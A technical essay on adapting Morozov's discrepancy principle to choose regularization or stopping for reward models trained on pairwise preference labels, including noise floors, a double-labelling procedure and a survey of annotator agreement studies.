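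Smoothing also makes the rule less sensitive to errors in v. If we overstate v by 10% in this example, the raw threshold moves by 0.1v, three times the typical random fluctuation. The smoothed threshold moves by only 0.002v, less than half that fluctuation.

Celisse and Wahl's rule requires choosing a new number, α₀. With gradient descent and α₀ of about 1/√n, the rule reaches the standard rate for ν from 0 to 2. If a lower bound on the smoothness is known, this range moves upward. Celisse and Wahl also show how to compute α₀ from the inputs alone. Averyanov and Celisse (2020), in *Early stopping and polynomial smoothing in regression with reproducing kernels*, instead weight each pattern by a power of its singular value. They prove optimal rates for kernels with finitely many patterns and for Sobolev classes, which contain functions with a given number of well-behaved derivatives. In their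 simulations, the rule performed about as well as cross-validation.

Nguyen and Mücke find that a poor choice of α₀, in either direction, makes the smoothed rule stop too early. At one scale the weighted residual can look like noise while another scale still shows missing signal. Their remedy is to test many scales at once. At step t they check the inequality for α₀ = 1/t, 1/(et), 1/(e²t) and so on down to about 1/n, and they stop only when it holds at all of them. This takes about log n tests per step. The squared prediction error is then of order

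n^(−(ν+1)/(ν+1+b))

for every ν from 0 upward, where b, between 0 and 1, describes how fast the effective dimension grows as α shrinks (no faster than α^(−b)). No method can improve on this rate, and the rule uses neither ν nor b directly.

The theorem multiplies the threshold by a constant that may depend on ν, b and other unknown properties of the problem, so the rule needs somewhat more prior knowledge than the rate suggests. Nguyen and Mücke conjecture that the constant can be 1. They ran 200 repetitions of a simulation with 1,000 training points, three input features, a linear target and noise of variance 1, and also tested a real dataset on the strength of concrete. In both, Celisse and Wahl's single-scale rule tended to stop too early, and its stopping time varied more.

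### From kernels to wide networks

Working with a full kernel takes on the order of n³ operations. Nguyen and Mücke reduce this to the order of nM² log n by replacing the kernel with M random features, which are simple functions of the input with randomly drawn parameters. Their procedure also chooses M, increasing it until the approximation error is small compared with N/n. In the simulations, M usually settled near √n times the number of input features, and adding more random features barely changed the test error.

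The neural tangent kernel connects random features to neural networks. If a network is wide enough, its weights move so little during training that its output stays close to a linear function of them. Gradient descent on the squared loss then behaves like kernel regression, with a kernel that depends only on the initial weights. Nguyen and Mücke prove that a two-layer network with smooth activations, trained this way, achieves the same rate as the kernel method. Their version of the rule computes the stopping time from the kernel instead of the network's residual, because that is faster, and the theory guarantees that the network stays close to the kernel method.

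The theorem requires the width M to be large enough that (log n)⁸/M, times an unspecified constant, is at most N/n. Neither N nor the widths in the search can exceed n. If the constant is 1, no width meets this condition for any realistic sample until n reaches about 200 billion. The true requirement may be far milder, but the simulations don't test this because they use kernels and train no networks.

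### Stochastic gradient descent

The results so far concern methods that use all the data at every step, but developers train large models by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the weights using a few observations at a time. *Minimax-Optimal Early Stopping for SGD via the Discrepancy Principle* (Jahn, Pillaud-Vivien and Schertzer, 2026) analyses the simplest version, which draws one observation per step and keeps the step size constant. As in Morozov's setting, the noise in the data has a known bound, and the only randomness is in the order of the draws.

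Under their conditions, stopping when the residual reaches the noise level times a safety factor makes the root-mean-square error shrink at the best rate from the classical theory, up to a factor that depends on the step size and how evenly the patterns spread over the observations. The proof covers only fairly rough truths, which means ν must be below 1/2 if the squared singular values fall like 1/j².

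The safety factor now depends on the step size. Each update fits one observation and slightly disturbs the fit to the others, which keeps the residual from settling. Jahn and colleagues measure this effect with a feedback strength h, which is proportional to the step size. They require h to be at most 1/4 and the safety factor to exceed 1/(1 − h), which is about 1.33 when h = 1/4.

The tests used problems with 4,096 observations and 256 patterns, with 256 runs for each combination of settings. Within the theorem's range, every run stopped. The median run took less than twice as many steps as Landweber's method (gradient descent on all the data), and the median error was at most 1% larger. The theorem's threshold for the safety factor was conservative, since the behaviour changed near 1/√(1 − h), or 1.15 at h = 1/4. Below that level, the outcome depended on the problem. When the squared singular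 values fell slowly, 98% of the runs with a safety factor of 1.01 at h = 1/4 had not stopped by the step limit, which was far more steps than Landweber's method needed.

Jahn and colleagues point out that under random noise the safety factor should exceed 1 by only about 1/√n, which is 0.016 for 4,096 observations, because a larger factor leaves signal unfitted. SGD with a constant step size keeps the residual above the threshold set by such a small factor. Smaller steps reduce h, which narrows the gap, but they require more updates. The theorem does not cover random noise at any step size.

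### When the forward map must be learned

Morozov's setting also assumes that we know the map A from the unknown to the data. Economists often don't. Someone who wants to know how price affects demand can't simply compare prices with sales, because hidden conditions such as a holiday move both. A change in shipping costs may help, if it affects demand only through the price. Write X for the price, Y for the sales and Z for the shipping cost. The unknown function h₀ then satisfies

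E[h₀(X) | Z] = E[Y | Z].

Here A averages a function of X over the distribution of X given Z, and one has to learn that distribution from data. Tan and Syrgkanis adapt the discrepancy rule to this problem.

The raw squared residual isn't useful here because it includes the full variance of Y around its average given Z, however good the estimate is. One of the two methods predicts Y from Z, then measures on separate data how far the model's predictions are from these. The other fits a critic, a flexible function of Z, to whatever the model leaves unexplained. The discrepancy is the part of the residual that the critic can predict, so noise unrelated to Z mostly drops out. As with smoothing, the rule depends on the part of the residual where missing signal could appear.

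The search for the penalty starts at 2, moves down as in Morozov's rule, and stops when the discrepancy is at most 1.5 times a bound on the statistical error. This bound takes the place of Morozov's δ. With ν = 1, the squared strong error is on the order of δₙ, the critic method's statistical error scale, which shrinks as the sample grows. The theorems require bounded outcomes, a function class that contains h₀, and a valid bound on the statistical error, but the theory gives that bound only up to unspecified constants.

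For the simulations, Tan and Syrgkanis therefore estimated the threshold from the data, as the discrepancy the critic would find by chance in a residual of pure noise. Their theorems don't cover this version. They tested every combination of three strengths of the link between X and Z, three noise levels, five sample sizes from 500 to 8,000 and two shapes of h₀, for a total of 90 settings with 50 datasets each. The best fixed penalty ranged from 1/512 to 2. For each setting, the table gives the critic method's mean squared error divided by that of the best fixed penalty. A ratio of 1 means the method did as well as choosing the penalty with knowledge of the truth.

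| Choice of penalty | Strong error, geometric mean | Strong error, worst setting | Weak error, geometric mean | Weak error, worst setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrepancy rule, estimated threshold | 1.15 | 1.83 | 1.25 | 1.98 |
| Discrepancy rule, theoretical threshold with constants set to 1 | 1.24 | 2.52 | 1.59 | 3.56 |
| Best single penalty for all settings | 1.56 | 8.17 | 1.56 | 7.75 |
| No penalty | 172 | 7,908 | 105 | 5,179 |

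Tan and Syrgkanis picked the single penalty after seeing all the results, which gave it an advantage. Even so, the rule with the estimated threshold had the lower strong error in 58 of the 90 settings. The rule was better by more than two standard errors in 43 settings and worse by more than two in 12.

Using the wrong noise level can increase the error substantially, though. Halving the constant in the theoretical threshold raised the worst strong-error ratio from 2.52 to 14.8, and doubling it raised the ratio to 8.2. The method that learns the distribution of X given Z with a neural network was also less stable. In the linear design, its search ended at the weakest available penalty in 7% of datasets overall and in 17% to 20% of those with 8,000 observations. In a second, nonlinear design, its weak-error ratio was 1.64, compared with 1.23 for the best single penalty.

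### What preference data would have to supply

All of these theorems use squared loss. For the kernel methods, this makes the fitted values a linear function of the observed values, so the residual splits exactly into missed signal and leftover noise. The effective dimension depends on the inputs and on α, but not on the observed values. Reward models use cross-entropy loss, which makes the fitted values nonlinear in the labels, so the split is no longer exact.

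The kernel theorems also assume that noise is added to f and has the same variance at every input. For a yes-or-no label, the variance depends on the unknown choice probability, so there is no single variance v to put into the threshold. Celisse and Wahl treat v as known, and Nguyen and Mücke note that one can estimate it from the data without losing the guarantees. Estimating it is plausible for measurements of a smooth quantity but harder for preference data, where most pairs have only one label and there are no repeated labels to show how much of the disagreement with the model is noise.

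The guarantees for kernels and wide networks apply to average error on new inputs from the same distribution as the training data. Fresh test pairs from the same source meet this condition, but training then shifts the policy toward answers that the labelled pairs may not cover.

Finally, the neural-network theorem assumes that the network stays close to its linear approximation throughout training. Nguyen and Mücke expect the result to extend from two layers to many, but they have not proved it. A reward model is a deep language model, and its internal features may change as it learns from the labels. If they do, the patterns and singular values also change, and an effective dimension computed at the start no longer measures how much noise the model has fitted.

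## What would the rule say for choices between two answers?

Morozov's rule compares a fit's residual with the residual that the truth would leave. For preference labels, the truth's residual is the noise floor, which is the average loss that the true choice probabilities would still have on the labels. A developer who knew the floor could weaken the regularization until the training loss fell to it. But the floor depends on the rewards that the developer is trying to learn.

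### Noise that depends on the rewards

Take one pair of answers. Let p be the true chance that an annotator prefers the first answer, and q the chance that the reward model predicts. The label y is 1 if the annotator chose the first answer and 0 otherwise. The expected cross-entropy loss on this label is

H(p) + KL(p ‖ q), where H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

H(p) is the entropy of the label, measured in nats because the logarithms are natural. The KL term is zero when q = p, so the lowest possible cross-entropy is the average of H(p) over all pairs.

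The Brier loss is the squared difference (q − y)². Its expected value is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²,

so its floor is the average of p(1 − p). This is the variance of the label, which takes the place of the constant variance v in regression. Anything above the floor is squared error in the fitted probabilities.

The Brier score and the logarithmic score can both be used as training losses. In *Judging with Confidence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) define p as the chance that a randomly chosen member of a population prefers one of the answers. They prove that both scores reward a model most for reporting p, except that extreme values are clipped slightly under the logarithmic score.

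Under the Bradley–Terry model, the reward difference determines p and therefore both floors:

| Reward difference | Chance of choosing the better answer | Cross-entropy floor (nats) | Brier floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.693 | 0.250 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.582 | 0.197 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.365 | 0.105 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.191 | 0.045 |
| 5 | 99% | 0.040 | 0.007 |

In Morozov's setting, δ is a property of the measuring instrument and doesn't depend on the unknown f, but in choices between two answers, the unknown rewards determine the noise. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) simulated 300,000 labels from a Bradley–Terry model. Random sampling from the model was enough to make 33.6% of them differ from the labels that the rewards would have given without noise.

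The floor also depends on how that percentage is spread across pairs. If every pair had the same 33.6% chance of a contrary label, the Brier floor would be 0.223. If 67.2% of the pairs were coin flips and the rest were certain, the share of contrary labels would still be 33.6%, but the floor would be 0.168.

### Photon counts pose a similar problem

Astronomers and microscopists also have to deal with noise that depends on the unknown they want to estimate. Their cameras count photons, which produces Poisson noise, and its variance in each pixel equals the expected count there. *Automatic parameter selection for the TGV regularizer in image restoration* (di Serafino and Pragliola, 2022) describes the usual adaptation of Morozov's rule to this noise. The adapted rule measures the residual by a KL divergence between the observed and predicted counts, and its threshold is the expected value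 of that divergence. This value is hard to calculate exactly, so the common version of the rule takes it to be 1/2 per pixel.

For a bright pixel with expected count λ, the divergence is close to (count − λ)²/(2λ). The average of (count − λ)² is λ, so the unknown brightness cancels and leaves 1/2. This approximation fails in dark pixels. With an expected count of 0.01, the expected divergence is about 0.05, a tenth of what the rule assumes. Di Serafino and Pragliola note that the rule restores images poorly when few photons arrive.

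A single preference label resembles a very dark pixel in that its expected divergence is not always about 1/2. The KL divergence between a 0-or-1 label and a predicted probability p is the cross-entropy loss. If p is correct, the expected loss is the entropy H(p), which ranges from 0 to 0.69 and equals 1/2 only when p is close to 80% or 20%. If many annotators labelled the same pair, the total divergence between their observed frequency and p would average about 1/2, but most preference datasets have one label per pair.

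Werner and Hohage (2018), in *Convergence rates in expectation for Tikhonov-type regularization of Inverse Problems*, use the log-likelihood of individual photon positions as the residual. On average, this residual equals the KL divergence from the truth plus an unknown constant, which is the loss that the truth itself would incur. They write that the discrepancy rule is therefore "not applicable in an obvious way", and they instead choose α by comparing solutions with one another. In preference learning, the unknown constant is the cross-entropy noise floor.

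Mathematicians have a discrepancy theory for KL residuals. In *Variational regularisation for inverse problems with imperfect forward operators*, Bungert, Burger and colleagues (2020) define the noise level as a bound on the mismatch between the exact data and the observations, and choose α so that the residual equals that level. They show how the error shrinks as the noise level goes to zero. Adding preference pairs doesn't lower the noise level, because a million pairs with p = 0.8 have the same average mismatch as a hundred. Only more labels per pair would reduce it.

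One might try to compute the floor from the fitted model's own probabilities. In *Whiteness-based parameter selection for Poisson data in variational image processing*, Bevilacqua, Lanza and colleagues (2022) discuss an imaging rule of this kind that they call nearly exact. Its threshold comes from simulations and changes with the regularization parameter. The rule performed very well in experiments, but no theorem guarantees that only one parameter value satisfies it, and several can satisfy it when many pixels are empty.

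For preference labels, the same idea fails completely. Suppose that the reward is a weighted sum of features and that the developer minimizes the total cross-entropy plus a squared penalty (α/2)‖w‖², where w is the vector of weights. Setting the gradient to zero and multiplying by w gives

total training loss = total entropy of the fitted probabilities − α‖w‖².

The training loss is therefore never above the floor that the model implies, however strong the penalty. In the example with three wins out of three, the fit with α = 1 has an average loss of 0.35 and an implied floor of 0.60. With α = 0.1, they are 0.08 and 0.28. A rule that used this floor would accept the strongest regularization immediately, and the model would learn nothing from the labels, so the floor has to be estimated from something other than the fitted model.

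### What a second label reveals

*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) uses a medical example to show why single labels aren't enough. A model looks at X-ray scans and gives each a 50% chance of showing a bone that needs a cast. This could mean that every scan is ambiguous, or that half the patients clearly need a cast, half clearly don't, and the model can't tell them apart. With one doctor's opinion per scan, the labels look the same in both cases, but with two independent opinions, the doctors disagree half the time in the first case and never in the second.

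The same comparison gives the Brier floor. Two independent labels on a pair disagree if the first favours answer A and the second favours B, or the reverse. The probability of this is

p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p).

Averaged over all pairs, the Brier floor is exactly half the disagreement rate. If two labels agree on 73% of pairs, they disagree on 27%, and the floor is 0.135. Measured agreement rates vary between datasets. The formula holds whether or not preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, and p may differ from pair to pair.

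The estimate requires the two labels to be independent, and both annotators must come from the pool that supplied the training labels. If annotators confer, or if one person gives both labels and remembers the first choice, the labels will agree too often. The estimated floor will then be too low, and a reward model trained by the rule will fit the labels too closely.

Cross-entropy has no such formula, because pairs with the same disagreement rate can have different entropies. Consider two datasets with 73% agreement:

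- Annotators choose at random on 54% of the pairs and are unanimous on the rest. The average entropy is 0.54 × 0.693, or 0.374 nats.
- Every pair has p = 0.839. The average entropy is 0.441 nats.

These are the lowest and highest possible values at this agreement rate. The 0.067-nat gap between them is large compared with the effect of the errors the rule is meant to detect. If every pair has p = 0.839 and the fitted probabilities are off by 0.05, the cross-entropy rises by only about 0.01 nats.

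More labels per pair narrow the range. With k labels on each pair, you can estimate the averages of p, p² and so on up to pᵏ. The Brier floor is the average of p − p², so two labels are enough to estimate it. Entropy isn't a polynomial in p, so no fixed number of labels determines it exactly. Ahdritz and colleagues approximate it with a polynomial, which takes more labels per item. A third label doesn't help here, because all three agree with probability 1 − 3p(1 − p), and two labels already give the average of p(1 − p). A fourth label does help, because four labels split two against two on 20% of the pairs in the dataset with coin flips, but on only 11% when every pair has p = 0.839.

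### The rule, step by step

Since the Brier floor is the one that two labels can measure, a discrepancy rule for preference data could run as follows:

1. Draw a random sample of pairs and collect a second, independent label for each from another annotator in the same pool.
2. Halve the share of pairs on which the two labels disagree. This is the estimated Brier floor.
3. Multiply the floor by a safety factor τ slightly above 1 to get the threshold.
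4. Check the prior guess that all answers are equally good. It predicts 50% for every pair, so its Brier loss is 0.25 on every label. If the threshold is 0.25 or more, keep the prior guess.
5. Otherwise, train the reward model with a large α, compute its average Brier loss on the training labels, and repeat with smaller and smaller values. Stop at the first α whose loss is no larger than the threshold. With early stopping, saved checkpoints take the place of the different values of α.
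6. If the loss never reaches the threshold, check whether the reward model is too rigid or the estimated floor is too low.

The developer can still train on cross-entropy and use the Brier loss only to decide when to stop. A smaller α then never raises the penalized fit's cross-entropy, but it may occasionally raise the Brier loss, which is why step 5 refers to the first crossing.

As in regression, the safety factor must be very close to 1. With a floor of 0.135 and τ = 1.1, the predicted probabilities can still have a mean squared error of 0.0135, which is a typical error of about 0.12. For example, the model might predict 72% or 96% when the true probability is 84%.

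### Why the training loss can fall below the floor

No model can have an expected loss below the floor on fresh labels, but its loss on the training labels can fall below the floor because each extra parameter lets the model fit some of the noise.

The size of the effect can be calculated for a logistic regression fitted to n labels, with k weights that cover all the relevant features and k much smaller than n. If every pair has the same p, except that p becomes 1 − p when the answers are swapped, fitting the weights makes the average training Brier loss about p(1 − p)k/n lower than the loss of the true probabilities. It makes the expected loss on fresh labels higher by about the same amount. For cross-entropy, both differences are about k/(2n), whatever the value of p.

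With 10,000 labels, p = 0.839 and 1,000 parameters, the Brier loss is about 0.122 on the training labels and 0.149 on new ones. With more parameters than labels, the training loss can approach zero.

As in kernel regression, a training loss equal to the floor does not show that the model has found the truth, because missed signal and absorbed noise can offset each other. Suppose that a fit with 500 parameters misses 0.007 of squared signal and absorbs about as much noise. Its training loss equals the floor of 0.135, but its loss on fresh labels is again about 0.149.

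For the same reason, step 5 must use the training labels. The expected loss on held-out labels equals the floor plus the squared error, so it reaches the floor only if the model is perfect. The loss that training software usually logs has a similar problem during a single pass over the data, because the software computes the loss on each batch just before the model learns from it. To apply the rule after a single pass, the developer has to recompute the loss on labels that the model has already learned from.

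### How precise is the comparison?

As in regression, the loss of the true probabilities on a particular set of labels varies around its expected value, which here is the floor. At p = 0.839, the true probability has a Brier loss of 0.026 when the annotator makes the more likely choice and 0.704 otherwise. The standard deviation of the loss is 0.25 for a single label and about 0.0025 for the average over 10,000 labels.

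An error of 0.05 in every fitted probability would also raise the loss by 0.05² = 0.0025. With 10,000 labels, the rule therefore can't reliably distinguish a perfect model from one that predicts 79% or 89% where the truth is 84%. The fluctuation shrinks like 1/√n, and the smallest detectable error in the probabilities is the square root of the fluctuation, so halving that error takes sixteen times as many labels.

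This example is close to the worst case. The standard deviation per label is |2p − 1| × √(p(1 − p)), which never exceeds 0.25 and is zero when p is 0.5 or 1. In the dataset with 54% coin flips and 46% certain choices, the Brier loss of the true probabilities on a fixed set of pairs therefore wouldn't fluctuate.

Estimating the floor adds a larger error. With 1,000 double-labelled pairs and a true disagreement rate of 27%, the measured rate has a standard deviation of 1.4 percentage points. The floor is half the measured rate, so its error is about 0.007, nearly three times the fluctuation of the training loss. If the estimate is too low by that amount, the fit can absorb as much extra noise as about 500 unnecessary parameters would before the rule stops it. Reducing this error to 0.0025 would take about 7,900 double-labelled pairs, almost as many pairs as the training set contains.

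| Source of error | Size in Brier loss | Equivalent error in every fitted probability |
|---|---|---|
| Fluctuation of the truth's loss, 10,000 labels | 0.0025 | 0.05 |
| Estimated floor, 1,000 double-labelled pairs | 0.0070 | 0.08 |
| Both together, if independent | 0.0074 | 0.09 |
| Safety factor of 1.1 | 0.0135 | 0.12 |

All of these figures are calculations from the formulas above, not results of an experiment. They assume that every pair has p = 0.839.

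Money spent on second labels can't be spent on labeling new pairs. Li and colleagues trained language models as judges with 50,000 labels, putting either one label on each of 50,000 prompts or ten on each of 5,000. For Gemma-2-9B, the best result with single labels had a mean squared error of 0.076 in the predicted probabilities, against 0.097 for the best result with repeated labels. The comparison isn't clean, because the single-label approach used reinforcement learning and the repeated-label approach used supervised training. The labels also came from another language model playing different personas, not from people. Still, the result suggests that a developer should double-label only a sample.

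A developer who keeps such a sample out of training can use it more efficiently by multiplying the two residuals for each pair, (q − y₁)(q − y₂), where y₁ and y₂ are the pair's labels. Because the labels are independent, the expected value of the product is the squared error, (q − p)², with no floor to subtract. When the model is correct, the average over 1,000 pairs with p = 0.839 has a standard deviation of 0.0043, compared with 0.0074 for the training loss and the estimated floor together. This is no longer Morozov's rule, because it estimates the error on new pairs directly, and the developer would choose the α with the smallest estimate instead of stopping at a threshold.

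### Has anyone tried it?

Two literature searches in December 2026 found no paper that applies a Morozov-type rule to a reward model or to DPO. The closest recent theory (Nguyen and Mücke; Jahn and colleagues) covers regression and linear inverse problems, not preference labels.

The nearest precedent in reward modelling is *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), which trained reward models on people's choices between short video clips. The method tunes a squared penalty so that the average loss on held-out labels stays between 1.1 and 1.5 times the average training loss. It also assumes that people make errors at a constant rate however obvious the choice is, which would keep the noise floor above zero even for very large reward differences.

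Like Morozov's rule, this one adjusts the penalty to reach a target, but the target is a ratio between two losses and doesn't involve the noise floor. The ratio mostly reflects how much noise the model has absorbed, because absorbed noise pushes the two losses apart, while missed signal raises both. A reward model that ignores the labels has a cross-entropy of 0.693 on both sets, so the ratio is 1 and the rule would correctly weaken the penalty.

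The lower limit of 1.1 requires some overfitting even when the model has nothing left to learn. In the logistic example with a cross-entropy floor of 0.441 and no missed signal, a ratio of 1.1 corresponds to about 420 fitted parameters for 10,000 labels and about 42,000 for a million. With a million labels, a model that needed only 420 parameters would have to fit far more noise to stay within the range.

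## How noisy are human preference labels?

The discrepancy rule's threshold depends on how often two independent labels on the same pair disagree. Published agreement rates range from 44% to 90%, and both figures come from the same set of labels. The rate varies with how researchers chose the pairs, whether annotators could declare a tie, and whose labels researchers compared.

### Two people, one pair

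In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), Lv, Zhou and colleagues asked experts to choose the better of two AI-written research reports on the same question. Three experts from a pool of 16 judged each of 5,651 pairs, with no option to declare a tie. Two experts judging the same pair agreed 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8% of the pairs.

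Lv and colleagues also report Fleiss' kappa, which is the agreement above chance divided by the maximum possible agreement above chance. If two options are equally common, chance agreement is 50%, so 71.4% agreement gives a kappa of 0.428. Kappa was 0.503 for law, 0.476 for science and technology, 0.371 for daily life and 0.348 for the arts. On the same assumption, agreement was about 75% for law and 67% for the arts.

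Some features of the study raised agreement, but the choice of pairs lowered it. The experts trained on 20 practice pairs and had guidelines with a suggested time of 10 to 15 minutes per pair and rules for which criterion took priority when criteria conflicted. Reviewers discarded weak reports and kept only the two best for each question, so few pairs had an obvious winner.

Lv and colleagues treat 71.4% as a practical upper bound on the accuracy of any model trained on these labels, but a model could score higher. If each expert had an 82.7% chance of choosing the better report in every pair, two experts would agree 71.4% of the time. A model that always chose the better report would then match a single expert 82.7% of the time and the majority of three experts 92%. The bound is correct only if experts are either evenly split or unanimous on every pair.

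Agreement was higher in *TaP* (Jin, Shen and colleagues, 2025). Three PhD students judged 300 pairs of Chinese-language answers, with ties allowed, and any two of them agreed on 77% to 80% of the pairs. The answers came from a pool of 65 models ranging from 0.5 billion to 236 billion parameters, so many pairs probably had a clear winner.

Early RLHF papers reported somewhat lower agreement rates. Jin and colleagues put their usual range at 60% to 75%, citing 2022 papers from Anthropic and OpenAI among others. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) gives 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its annotators on HH-RLHF, the company's public dataset of conversations judged for helpfulness and harmlessness. Wu also recruited 50 people online to judge HH-RLHF pairs, and their choices matched the existing labels only 56.1% of the time.

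### What happens to ties

In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), annotators compared research ideas. Two annotators gave the same verdict 44% of the time and chose opposite sides 10% of the time. In the other 46% of cases, one declared a tie and the other didn't. The agreement rate is therefore 44% if those cases count as disagreement and 90% if they don't.

Neither number applies to a reward model trained on forced choices. If annotators had to choose and settled each tie by an independent coin flip, half of the 46% would become disagreements. Total disagreement would then be at least 33%, and agreement at most 67%.

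*Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) found a similar pattern among five annotators who judged 120 pairs. In 63% of disagreements between two annotators, one called a tie and the other chose a side. When both chose a side, kappa averaged 0.68, or about 84% agreement if each side wins half the time. The researchers had already dropped a sixth annotator who agreed less with the rest, which raises the measured agreement.

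Pilot studies have led researchers to opposite designs. Lv and colleagues banned ties because a tie option had made borderline pairs the noisiest part of their pilot data. Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, found that making people choose between two reasonable replies added noise and lowered agreement, so they instead asked whether each reply was reasonable. A forced choice leaves near-ties in the data but records each as something close to a coin flip, which the Bradley–Terry model can represent by a reward difference near zero.

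### One person, asked twice

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) measured how consistently people repeat their own judgments. Participants compared pairs of answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. In each pair, one answer was written with access to their personal memories and the other without. Ten of them returned three days later and judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68.0%. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called an answer "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better".

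Under the Bradley–Terry model, a larger reward difference makes choices more predictable, so strong preferences should be more consistent than slight ones. But the sample is small: even if all 75 comparisons were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the overall rate would run from about 57% to 77%, and the gap between strong and slight preferences could be due to chance. The scale also had an "about the same" option, so a change from a slight preference to a tie probably counted as inconsistency.

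Test–retest agreement and agreement between people are related. For one pair, let pᵢ be the chance that annotator i chooses answer A, and let p be the average over all annotators. Then

p(1 − p) = average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + variance of the pᵢ.

The left side is half the rate at which two people disagree, which is this response pair's contribution to the Brier floor. The first term on the right is half the rate at which one person disagrees with themselves, and the second is stable disagreement between people. If two people agreed 70% of the time and one person repeated their own choice 80% of the time, the floor would be 0.15, with 0.10 from inconsistency and 0.05 from stable differences.

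People should therefore agree with themselves at least as often as with one another. The 68.0% here is below the experts' 71.4% only because the two studies used different people and tasks. Separating the two terms requires measuring both self-agreement and agreement between people on the same pairs. The memory study couldn't do this because each participant judged answers to their own questions.

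### Mistakes, tastes and shared bias

*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) uses "noise" only for disagreement caused by errors, such as lapses of attention and unclear guidelines. It counts disagreement that comes from people's beliefs and experiences as signal. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) concluded that most disagreement is signal in this sense. They found diverging preferences in 39% and 24% of the pairs in two datasets of 10,000 and 12,000 pairs, each pair judged by several annotators. They then sorted the causes in samples of these pairs into ten categories, allowing more than one per pair. Differences in length played a part in 38% and 44% of the sampled pairs, and errors in the answers in only 14% and 24%.

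These causes are the researchers' interpretations. No annotator judged a pair twice, so a disagreement over answer length could come from two people with fixed, opposite tastes or from one person who wavers. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded how annotators read the answers, partly to help separate differing opinions from low confidence and careless work.

Stable disagreement between annotators is still noise for a reward model that gives each answer one score, because one score can't match opposite preferences. A model with separate parameters for each annotator could treat some of that disagreement as signal.

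Agreement rates don't reveal biases that all annotators share. If all annotators favour confident answers regardless of accuracy, their labels agree, and the bias looks like a real preference. Detecting it requires an outside standard. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) compared human labels with a programmed reward in simulated robot-control tasks. The labels contradicted the reward in 60% of comparisons on one dataset and 55% on another. Random mistakes alone should not push the rate above 50%, so the annotators were probably judging something other than the reward.

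*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) compared overall quality scores for text with separate ratings of ten types of error. Refusals affected the scores most, while factual errors and inconsistencies affected them much less.

Averaging over many people doesn't remove a shared bias either. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which collects preferences about advertising in chatbot answers, repeatedly split its labels into random halves and compared the pooled preferences of each half. The reliability was about 0.97, because individual noise largely cancels when labels are pooled. A bias shared by all the annotators would appear in both halves, so it wouldn't lower the reliability.

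### Why 39% noise does not mean 61% agreement

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) report a much higher noise figure for HH-RLHF in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*. They ran Cleanlab, a tool for finding mislabelled data, on several preference datasets. It flagged 125,334 of 321,600 HH-RLHF samples (38.97%). The rates for the other datasets ranged from 1.44% for PKU-SafeRLHF to 47.77% for SHP.

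Cleanlab looks for label errors without using repeated labels. It flags an example when a classifier that wasn't trained on that example assigns a high enough probability to a label other than the recorded one. A weak classifier therefore makes the labels look noisier, and if the classifier has learned biases the annotators share, Cleanlab won't flag the errors those biases cause.

Pan and colleagues' method may add to the problem because it scores single answers instead of comparing two. HH-RLHF has 160,800 training pairs, exactly half their number of samples, which suggests that they labelled one answer in each pair as good and the other as bad. If so, an annotator who correctly chose the better of two poor answers could appear to have made a mistake.

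If 38.97% were the flip rate ε for every pair, two independent annotators would agree only 52% of the time, which is below both human agreement rates observed on this dataset. A 63% agreement rate between annotators from one pool would correspond to a flip rate of about 25%.

*RLTHF* (2025) also arrives at 25% for HH-RLHF, but with a different method. It trained a reward model on all the labels and counted those that the model contradicted. For TL;DR, a dataset of summaries, the figure was 20%. Flipping the contradicted labels improved the results of DPO on both datasets, which suggests that the flips corrected more labels than they spoiled. But the count depends on how closely the reward model fits its training data, and a model that fitted every label would contradict none. Using the count to decide how closely to fit would therefore be circular.

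### Is there always a preference to measure?

The rates so far take for granted that annotators have preferences, however noisily they report them. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, dispute this. They draw on decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion about, and on experiments in which rewording a question changed the answer. They sort annotations into four types:

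- **Non-attitudes:** The annotator has no preference and answers because the task demands it.
- **Constructed preferences:** The annotator forms a judgement on the spot from whatever stands out.
- **Measurement artifacts:** The response comes from a confusing task or careless reading.
- **Genuine preferences:** The response reflects a real value or taste, though perhaps not a firm one.

To help tell these apart, researchers can repeat a question later, reword it, change the order of presentation, or ask about the same value using different examples. These consistency checks would not reveal that two people consistently use "helpful" to mean different things, such as "informative" and "emotionally supportive".

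In the PRISM dataset, Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which one person scored the same answer to the same prompt at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They classed 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. One annotator scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of the comparisons between equivalent prompts. One person rated one version of a request to sabotage a nuclear reactor at 100 and another at 0.

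Ghafouri and colleagues argue that the types of inconsistency need different treatment and that the errors don't all average out, in response to the objection that richer noise models could account for them. The less consistent half of the PluriHarms annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points lower than the more consistent half, and removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The researchers also argue that inattention alone doesn't explain the inconsistency, because it persisted among annotators who passed attention checks. They leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

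The PRISM breakdown covers only cases chosen for their inconsistency, so it doesn't show that 57% of all labels are non-attitudes. Both datasets also score items one at a time, and those scores can shift without reversing a choice between two answers.

After four of each participant's 20 comparisons, Wu showed them a page that presented the rejected answer as their choice and asked them to justify it. Participants failed to notice 91% of the 200 swaps. Wu takes this as evidence that people construct preferences as they answer. But the page showed only one answer, so participants may have forgotten an unfamiliar text. The 91% is not a flip rate, and it doesn't show that the original choices were arbitrary.

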